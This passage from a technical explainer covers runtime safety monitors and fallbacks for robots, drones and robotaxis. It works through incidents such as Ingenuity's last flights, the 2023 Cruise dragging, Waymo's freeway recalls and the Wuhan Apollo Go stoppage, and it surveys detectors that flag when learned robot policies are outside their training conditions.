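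(tilt / 30°)² + (tilt rate / 120° per second)² < 1

At a tilt of 24 degrees and a rate of 60 degrees a second, the sum is 0.89 and the machine can recover. At the same tilt but 90 degrees a second, the sum is 1.2 and it may not recover. A monitor that checked only the tilt would treat the two states alike.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that would result from the advanced controller's next command. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the trusted controller's command replaces it.

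Suppose the corridor robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 2 m, so the recoverable region begins 2 m from the wall. With ten commands a second, the robot moves 20 cm per step. When it is 2.1 m away, one more step at full speed would leave it 1.9 m away, so the monitor has to apply the brakes now. If the monitor waited until the robot was about to touch the wall, no controller could prevent the collision.

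A real robot also keeps moving while its software detects a problem and its brakes respond, and it may be nearer to the wall than its estimate. The distance at which it must react is therefore:

reaction distance = v × delay + v² / 2a + position margin

For the margin, the table uses the 34 cm protection level from the four-sensor example.

| Speed | Delay | Travel during delay | Braking | Reaction distance |
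|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.34 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 s | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | 6.34 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.34 m |
| 1 m/s | 2 s | 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 2.84 m |

With a slow detector, a drone here travels farther before it reacts than while braking. At 10 m/s, it would cover 10 m during the one second that ArduPilot's failsafe waits, and 70 to 100 m before dead reckoning starts. Slowing down is also a useful fallback, because halving the speed cuts the reaction distance by more than half. PX4 uses the same braking formula to recommend how far inside a flight boundary a multicopter should react, and advises adding more distance for wind, delays and position uncertainty.

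*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* cautions that the safety guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the monitor both run correctly. The monitor also needs an accurate state estimate. Suppose the robot is 1 m closer to the wall than its estimate, and it reacts at an estimated distance of 3.34 m with a half-second delay. When the brakes take effect, it has 1.34 m left, and it hits the wall at about 1.15 m/s. A forward rangefinder would avoid this collision because it measures the distance to the wall directly, without relying on the robot's position on the map.

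Some systems have several trusted controllers. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs a set that run at different sampling rates, so that the system can stay safe without using more computing power than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also uses several, and calculates their recoverable regions while the system is running. It also considers safety filters, which adjust the advanced controller's commands instead of replacing them. These filters can require solving an optimisation problem at every step, and their commands may oscillate rapidly. Simply switching controllers takes less computation, which makes it easier to run on a small processor.

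Returning control is a harder decision. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional scheme the trusted controller stays in charge forever after it takes over, and that few researchers have worked on switching back. They propose a version for neural-network controllers that can switch back. Drone software varies in when it returns to normal operation. ArduPilot ends its vibration compensation 15 seconds after the filter returns to normal, but a drone flying home by dead reckoning continues home even if the satellite signal recovers. PX4's Descend mode ends when the position estimate recovers, and the drone resumes what it was doing. Resuming early saves the mission but risks repeated switching if the fault comes and goes.

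### Two flights of a Mars helicopter

NASA flew a small helicopter called Ingenuity on Mars from 2021 to 2024. Ignoring its camera helped it land on one flight, but losing camera data probably destroyed it on another.

The helicopter tracked its motion with inertial sensors and corrected their accumulating errors with a downward-looking camera that took 30 images a second. The software used each image's timestamp to predict where features on the ground should appear. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how this correction failed on the sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. About 54 seconds after take-off, one image was lost, and every later image carried the wrong timestamp. At the planned speed of 4 m/s, a timing error of one frame corresponds to 13 cm of travel. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more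 than 20 degrees.

The helicopter landed safely within about 5 m of its target, partly because engineers had designed the controller to stay stable despite large errors, including timing errors. It also helped that the software stopped using camera images in the final part of every descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth. Once it did so, the oscillation ended, and the helicopter levelled out and touched down at the intended speed. The designers had not meant this as a response to bad timestamps, but it was a good fallback because the last moments of the landing did not depend on the faulty images.

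On its final flight, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity had reached smooth sand ripples, but its software needed visible texture such as pebbles. The camera's timing was not the problem. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reconstructs a short vertical flight to 12 m. The helicopter began its descent after 19 seconds, and about a second later the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground.

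The helicopter had to land within a narrow range of vertical and horizontal speeds, and it needed the camera to keep its speed estimate accurate. Switching the camera off near the ground therefore works only if the estimate is good at that moment and the inertial sensors have to maintain it only briefly. On this flight, they had to maintain it for about 12 seconds. On Mars, a tilt error of 1 degree over that time would produce a speed error of nearly 0.8 m/s. On the previous flight, Flight 71, trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing, according to SpaceNews, and the helicopter touched down at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times the speed it was designed for. It survived, but the fallback had relied on the same failing estimate as normal flight.

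JPL's investigators think Flight 72 most likely also ended with a fast sideways touchdown, in which the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple and pitched and rolled so abruptly that all four blades snapped. They could not rule out other sequences, including one in which damage from the previous flight made a blade fail just before touchdown. They recommended better navigation over featureless ground. A second source of speed measurements that did not need surface texture would also have given the emergency landing usable speed data.

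### Machines that cannot simply stop

A car can reach a stable stopped state, which the automated-driving industry calls a minimal risk condition. A walking humanoid robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so it falls over if its controller stops or its power fails. Its last fallback is therefore to fall in a way that limits damage.

*SafeFall* (2025) describes a system of this kind for the Unitree G1, a full-scale humanoid. A small neural network monitors the robot's state and predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. The protective policy stays inactive until that prediction, then takes control and moves the body to limit the damage. In training, the policy was rewarded for protecting vulnerable components as well as for reducing the force of the impact. In tests on the real robot, falls with the policy went significantly better than unprotected falls. Demonstrations included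 a forward fall off a step and a fall caused by a rope while the robot was running at 3 m/s.

Unlike the switch in Simplex, this one acts after the robot has left the region from which its walking controller could recover. If it acts too early, the robot throws itself to the ground after a stumble it could have survived, and if it acts too late, there is no time to turn the body. A hip that dropped freely from 0.7 m would hit the floor in 0.38 seconds. A real fall takes somewhat longer because the body pivots around the feet, but the predictor and the policy together still have very little time. The predictor also depends on the robot's sensed state, so a false orientation could in principle set off a fall, much as a false roll estimate may have stopped the drone's motors.

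Researchers disagree about how closely a robot should imitate people when it falls. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that people protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm, whereas a robot needs repair if any part breaks, and its metal body neither absorbs the impact nor heals. During training, its robot therefore tries many ways of falling to find one that suits its body. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that ordinary trial-and-error training often failed to settle on a stable solution, and that imitating demonstrated movements worked better. Its robot also wore soft protectors and learned to turn so that they hit the ground first. The robot suffered no structural damage in repeated trials, but the paper says that reliable falling in varied situations will need larger and more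 varied sets of demonstrations.

These results mostly concern damage to the robot, but an arm that swings out to cushion the robot's fall could hit someone standing nearby. An emergency stop that cuts the power, the usual protection around industrial machinery, can also make the robot fall on a person. The International Organization for Standardization has a project, ISO 25785-1, on the safety of industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

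## What robotaxi incidents show about stopping as a fallback

A driverless taxi's usual last fallback is to stop in a "minimal risk condition". Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the industry's terms for automated driving, this stable stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name, and that safety is explicitly outside J3016's scope.

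A car can reach this condition by braking in its lane or by pulling over first. Braking in the lane takes little knowledge of the surroundings, but it leaves the car in traffic. To pull over, the software has to know where the kerb is, whether the space is free and whether anybody is in the way, so pulling over is higher on the ladder of fallbacks. Both stops also rely on the software recognising in time that the car should stop, on other drivers coping with a stationary car, and on somebody being able to get it moving again. In each of four incidents between 2023 and 2026, at least one of these assumptions was false.

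### A pullover with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars drove towards a crossing, and a pedestrian then entered it against the signal. Koopman reconstructed the events below from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned, and advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

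| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing. The software predicts that she will clear the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 s | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider that possibility. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her. |
| −2.0 s | The software loses steady track of her. |
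| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classifies a side impact. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The car begins to pull over. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
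| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest. |

If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have hit her. When it did brake, the software was no longer reliably identifying her as a pedestrian. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead that might be a person, which was a sensible response to an uncertain detection.

The car then needed a more accurate picture of the crash to choose its next action. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision-detection subsystem chooses the car's response after a crash based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The subsystem misclassified this crash as a side impact and made the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m).

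According to Koopman, the diagnosis relied on object tracking from just before the impact, when the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The software therefore chose its fallback using the same faulty picture of the world that had let the danger develop, a weakness it shared with Hitomi's Sun-angle check.

Other evidence contradicted the diagnosis. A camera on the left side showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The dragging ended because the left front wheel slipped, spinning at perhaps 32 km/h while the car moved at no more than 12 km/h, and the software responded by stopping the car. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Wheel slip was useful evidence because the software could detect it without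 knowing what the car had hit.

The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the car would probably have passed an ordinary self-test. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The filing describes the problem as one that could arise with a pedestrian low on the ground. Koopman notes that this pedestrian was at least partly on the car's bonnet before it ran her over, so the description may be too narrow. Koopman's broader rule is that a car should not move after a collision until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath. A brief wait for remote staff would also have helped, since they could see and hear what had happened, but the car moved off a twentieth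 of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to make the car clear the road so quickly.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waiting for remote staff works only if somebody is free to answer. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major roads. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

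Waymo's account does not give the number of cars that stopped or the number of people answering their requests, but a simple model shows how abruptly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 500 cars share 20 assistants, who take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per 100 minutes of driving. Together, the cars send five requests a minute and almost always get help immediately.

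In a blackout, each car sends one request for every five minutes of driving, so all 500 cars driving at once would send 100 requests a minute. The assistants can answer only 40 a minute, so the queue grows until only 200 cars are still moving, which together send 40 requests a minute. The other 300 are stopped, and each waits an average of 7.5 minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff or halving how often each moving car sends a request would cut the number of stopped cars to 100.

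A blackout makes many cars uncertain at once, too many for the original staffing, which would be ample if they became uncertain at different times. An operator that plans its staffing from the average number of requests will not anticipate these surges.

Waymo chose to reduce the confirmation requests. It had introduced them as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. On the day of the blackout, Waymo paused the service, directed cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

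More decisive driving is also risky, because police often direct traffic by hand when the lights are out. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a recall that followed a collision at such a junction. The car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. In the Cruise collision, too, a person who mattered to the car's next move had dropped out of view. Waymo completed the software update for the recall on 6 November 2026.

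### A hundred cars stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, at least 100 robotaxis stopped and police reported no injuries.

The police's preliminary finding was a system failure. Two days later, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their conclusions. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

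The most specific explanation comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy that stopped the cars where they were. Customer service also told a passenger quoted by FintecDaily that there was a network fault. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't an official finding.

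If it is right, the Wuhan cars made the opposite mistake to Cruise's. The Cruise car attempted a manoeuvre that required more information than it had. The Wuhan cars' sensors presumably still worked, so at least some of the cars could have left the traffic lanes, but their fallback didn't use the sensor data.

Stopping in a lane passes much of the risk to the drivers behind. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 74 m to stop. If a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stationary taxi 60 m ahead, that driver will hit it at about 47 km/h. The commentary reports several rear-end collisions in Wuhan.

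Some passengers could not get help either. One was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, according to the commentary. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system hung up when another passenger repeatedly pressed the emergency button, and that the passenger got through to customer service after more than 20 calls. But the passenger in FintecDaily's account reached an operator within seconds of pressing the button and was able to open the door and leave.

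Apollo Go returned to three outer districts of Wuhan in early August. A mandatory national standard, submitted for approval in June, would require automated cars to keep themselves under reasonable control when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. That requirement addresses the suspected weakness. A car would need enough computing power and map data on board to reach a safer place by itself, and engineers would have to test it with the connection switched off.

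### Driving on into closed lanes

The cars in Wuhan stopped where driving on might have been safer, whereas Waymo's cars on American freeways have repeatedly kept driving when they should have slowed down or stayed out. The first two rows of the table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later counts come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the update of 6 November.

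| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June |
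| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped driverless freeway trips and filed a new recall |

Waymo reported that the May incidents may have happened because the software didn't recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A better cone detector would help only with the first problem. An earlier recall shows that detection alone may not be enough. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

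The software in these cars lacked the information that a normally open lane had closed, which is a different problem from a kidnapped robot's wrong position estimate. A position check would probably not have caught it, because a few cones do not change the shape of the road. Falling back to a minimal risk condition offers no protection until something triggers the fallback.

Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to weak evidence because a slower car needs much less room to stop. It does little harm if the alarm is false, although a car much slower than the surrounding traffic can be a hazard. The update also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone.

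It did not prevent the incidents in October and November. On 10 November, a Waymo car also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

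Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November, it filed the new recall for 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that on 30 November the company was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

Waymo says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That overall record is strong, but it averages over all kinds of driving, so we can infer little from it about how the cars behave around road workers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before driverless trips can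 resume in California. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

Keeping the whole fleet off freeways is another fallback. It is dependable because no car has to recognise a closed lane, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

The incidents tend to cluster. From 1 October to 6 November, they averaged one every 4.6 days. If they were independent, three would fall on the same day only about once in 700 days. More likely, when one car fails to recognise a closure, the next car with the same software fails too. The operator can limit repeats by closing that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet after the first mistake, if somebody notices it quickly. Shared software also speeds up repairs. Waymo's June update reached every affected vehicle in two weeks.

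### Needless stops and missed hazards

If stopping would avert a hazard, a car should stop when the expected cost of continuing is higher than that of a needless stop. This gives a threshold for the probability of a hazard:

threshold = cost of needless stop / (cost of needless stop + cost of missed hazard)

If missing a hazard would do 1,000 times as much harm as stopping needlessly, the car should stop once the probability of a hazard reaches about 0.1%. But a stop does more harm when many other cars have stopped too. When 100 cars block main roads at once, ambulances may have no way round and remote staff cannot attend to every car. If each stop becomes 50 times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 5%. A threshold engineers tuned on single cars can therefore be badly wrong during a fleet-wide fault.

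The Cruise car should have stayed still under either threshold. It had just hit something that might have been a person, so the probability that somebody was underneath was surely above 5%, and waiting five seconds for remote staff would have done almost no harm.

Designers also have to decide what a car does when nobody answers. After a possible collision with a person, it should stay where it is for as long as necessary. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it can take its turn if it has a clear view and no officer is directing traffic. On a fast ring road, a car that has lost only its data connection should use its own sensors to get out of the traffic lanes.

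## Detecting that a learned agent is outside its training conditions

A policy that maps images straight to actions computes no innovation, so a robot arm trained only on cardboard boxes needs another way to detect that a box wrapped in shiny film is unfamiliar. Researchers have tried four substitutes. They can train a world model to predict the next observation and measure its error, or train several models and measure how much they disagree. They can also measure how far an observation lies from the training data, or check whether the policy's proposed actions are scattered or keep changing. Each method produces a score that should rise when the agent is outside its training conditions. Unlike the NIS of a filter that is working correctly, these scores have no known distribution, so engineers have to set the alarm threshold from recorded runs.

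### Prediction error

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes the simplest version. A world model predicts the robot's next few states, and the software later averages the differences between these predictions and the measurements. It does the same for the reward, the number used in training to score the agent's performance. Both errors stay nearly flat once the model is fully trained, so a fixed threshold is enough to detect a change. The method assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model is, since both learned from the same data.

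Raw prediction error also rises when the outcome is random. Suppose the arm drops a soft toy into a bin, where it comes to rest with a standard deviation of 10 cm around the middle. Even a perfect model will have an average squared error of 100 cm². Now suppose the shiny box slips 3 cm in the gripper, where the model's predictions are normally accurate to 0.5 cm. The squared error is only 9 cm², so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on the toy will miss the slip.

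Dividing each squared error by its expected variance solves this. The toy then scores 1 on average and the slip scores 36. This ratio is the NIS, except that a trained network has to supply the variance.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, use such a score and call it latent innovation. Their software divides a camera image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. From recent images, the arm's position and its planned actions, a network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number z. The score for a patch is the average of:

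½ × [(z − μ)² / σ² + ln(2πσ²)]

The first term in the brackets is the NIS for one number. The second penalises needlessly large predicted variances, which would make every error look small. But the network learned to predict variances from familiar situations, so in an unfamiliar one the variance may be as wrong as the mean.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble addresses this by training several networks on the same data from different starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree, even about how random the outcome is. Where there are few data to constrain them, their predictions tend to differ. The variance of their combined prediction splits into two parts:

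total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of their means

The first part estimates randomness and the second estimates ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The table gives an example with five models.

| Situation | Predicted means | Standard deviation of each model | Randomness | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy falls into bin | all 0 cm | 10 cm | 100 cm² | 0 cm² |
| Arm pulls shiny box | −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm² | 18 cm² |

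The total variance is 100 cm² for the toy and 19 cm² for the box, so an alarm based on the total would wrongly go off for the toy instead of the box.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two parts using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They take the entropy of the combined prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual ones. For two models that predict bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, their formula reduces to:

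disagreement = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))

If the centres are 2 cm apart and each model predicts 1 cm of noise, the disagreement is 0.38. If each model predicts 10 cm of noise, the disagreement is only 0.005, because 2 cm is small compared with the noise.

Software can fail to detect that a learned model is outside its training conditions if it checks only the outcome the model predicts. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose world model had no training data of the car entering a certain danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen there, it produced an image of the car somewhere safe, and a check on that image alone would find nothing unusual. They therefore measure disagreement about the transition, meaning what follows from a given state and action.

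Ensembles take more computing power, since every member has to run. Their members can also all give the same wrong answer, as three altimeters with a shared fault would.

### Distance from familiar observations

Engineers can also test the observation itself, without predicting it. A vision network converts each image into a list of numbers called features, and images with similar content usually get similar features. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, store the features of every image from a set of normal runs. During operation, the score is the distance from the current image's features to the nearest stored ones:

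score = min over k of distance(current features, stored features k)

The threshold is the value that best separates normal from anomalous images in a second, labelled set. Another common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which applies the NIS formula to features, using the mean and covariance of the stored features.

A trained novelty detector can replace the search through stored features. In random network distillation (RND), engineers give one network random weights and never train it, then train a second network to reproduce its outputs on familiar observations. On unfamiliar observations the two outputs usually differ, and the size of the difference is the novelty score. A random outcome, such as where the toy comes to rest, does not raise this score by itself, because the random network always gives the same output for the same input.

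All these methods measure unfamiliarity, but a policy may still succeed in unfamiliar conditions. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested three feature-distance detectors on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the box's size and proportions differed from those in training, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but the detectors raised an alarm in all of those successful runs.

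### Scattered and changing actions

Many recent policies sample their actions at random, so the software can draw several proposals from the same image and compare them. Each proposal is usually a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The simplest score is the variance of the proposals, but this can be high even in familiar conditions when a task has more than one good solution.

The variance of a policy's proposed actions can be a misleading measure of its uncertainty. Suppose half the proposals pass 20 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 20 cm to the right, and either route would work. Their variance is 400 cm². If the policy has no preferred route and its proposals are spread evenly across the same 40 cm, the variance is only 133 cm², although the policy is more uncertain. Entropy is higher in the more uncertain case. With the 40 cm divided into eight bins, it is 1 bit for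 the two clear routes and 3 bits for the even spread. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind, called action-chunk entropy.

The software can also check whether the policy's plans are consistent over time. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out the first eight and then plan again, which gives it two plans for the next eight. Comparing one sample from each plan would be misleading, since one might go left and the other right by chance. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), which instead samples a batch of plans each time. STAC measures the distance between the two batches' distributions for the actions they share, and adds up these distances over the run.

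This score can be high even when nothing is wrong. When a policy that was undecided between left and right commits to going left, its distribution changes sharply, and Römer and colleagues found that STAC typically gives a high score at such moments.

Sampling a large batch is slow, so a more recent detector, *ActProbe* (2026), uses only two signals computed from the actions: their inconsistency over time and the size of the movements in a chunk.

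### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns any of these scores into an alarm with a bounded false-alarm rate. It doesn't assume bell curves, and it allows successive scores within a run to be correlated. Engineers record M successful runs under normal conditions, note the highest score in each, and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. If δ is the false-alarm rate they can accept, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, with

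k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

For 50 runs and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 maxima.

If a new successful run comes from the same source as the 50 recorded ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold, which is the 49th smallest recorded maximum, only if it takes one of the top two places. The probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th smallest, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the target.

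By the same formula, engineers need at least 19 calibration runs to target a 5% false-alarm rate. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest maximum allows a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9.1%. Agia et al. and Römer et al. both calibrated their detectors on ten runs for real-robot tasks.

The 3.9% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that engineers might have recorded. About 28% of those sets would give a true rate above 5%, and about 3% would give one above 10%. The rate is per whole run, so a robot that performs 200 tasks a day would raise about eight false alarms a day.

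Scores often rise and fall during a task, so a threshold that changes over time can be tighter than a constant one, which has to sit above the highest normal peak. Engineers use some of the recorded runs to find the average score at each moment, and the others to find how far a whole run strays from that average. They then use the same ranking argument to set the width of the band around the average. Calibrating each moment separately would lose the guarantee. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent moments, 92% of successful runs would trigger at least one.

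The guarantee covers only successful runs like the recorded ones. Even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it, so the guarantee implies nothing about how many failures a detector catches. Agia notes that a guarantee about catching failures would require recorded failures as well as successes.

The false-alarm bound also may not hold when conditions change. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a different operator can invalidate it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, saw this when they gave real robots a crumpled towel to fold, or a green towel to clean with after training with only white and grey ones. Some detectors with thresholds set from normal runs flagged nearly every successful run, though Xu and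 colleagues note that many of these runs were slow or jerky and arguably should count as failures. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do that only after the robot has operated in them.

### Sentinel and FIPER

Several detectors combine signals because one signal often misses what another catches. Sentinel, the system that introduced STAC, also sends a video of the robot to a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The model uses a description of the task and the time limit to judge whether the robot is making progress. STAC is meant to catch erratic behaviour quickly, while the video check catches a robot that steadily does the wrong thing or stands still.

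In Agia's box-closing task, where most failures were erratic, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no false alarm in 94% of successful runs. In simulated tasks where the policy mostly stalled or wandered off, it detected only 44% of failures. Adding the video check increased this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

Agia tested STAC and the video check on ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair up to a table. STAC caught eight of the failures, the video check caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. The video check used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which took 14 seconds on average to answer. That delay matters more when a robot is about to knock something over than when it is standing still.

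Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, raises one only if an RND score for the observations and action-chunk entropy are both high, each summed over a short recent window. If the observation is unusual but the entropy is low, the policy may well still be working. Requiring both scores also preserves the conformal guarantee, because the pair can't raise more false alarms than either score alone.

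Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking them, pushing a T-shaped block, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The last two used real robots. The results depended heavily on the threshold.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Calibrated separately at each moment | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
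| Both scores high | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either score high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% |

FIPER's headline figure of 91% comes from the first row, which uses a threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. With that threshold, FIPER also flagged 35% of successful runs. With the constant threshold, which the guarantee does cover, it flagged 13% of successful runs but missed 41% of failures. Even 13% is above the target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, probably because many of the test runs took place in altered conditions.

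### Training on successes or on failures

FIPER, Sentinel and Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect need no examples of failure. This helps because failures can be expensive to stage and take too many forms to list. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, towel folding and cleaning up a spill. In simulation, they also raised the camera by 10 cm mid-run to imitate a bump.

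Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing would get 50%. The best results averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use whichever detection score did best in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

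The most consistent score was one of their own, logpZO. A network learns to transform the features of familiar observations into bell-curve noise, and the score is high when the network maps a new observation far from the centre of the curve. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled plans. STAC was too slow for their real robots.

Detectors trained on examples of failure can try to recognise failure itself rather than unfamiliarity. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, which are policies that follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. These models succeed in perhaps 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30 to 60% at new ones, so a detector that treated every new task as a failure would often be wrong. The SAFE detector is a small network that takes features from the model's last layer and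 outputs a failure score. It is trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures.

Some of the test tasks were held back from training. The table gives averages over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark. Each figure is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| Score | Learns from failures | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
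|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | Yes | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, network with memory | Yes | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Feature distance (cosine) | Yes | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| logpZO | Yes | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| RND | Yes | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | No | 71.3 | 70.8 |

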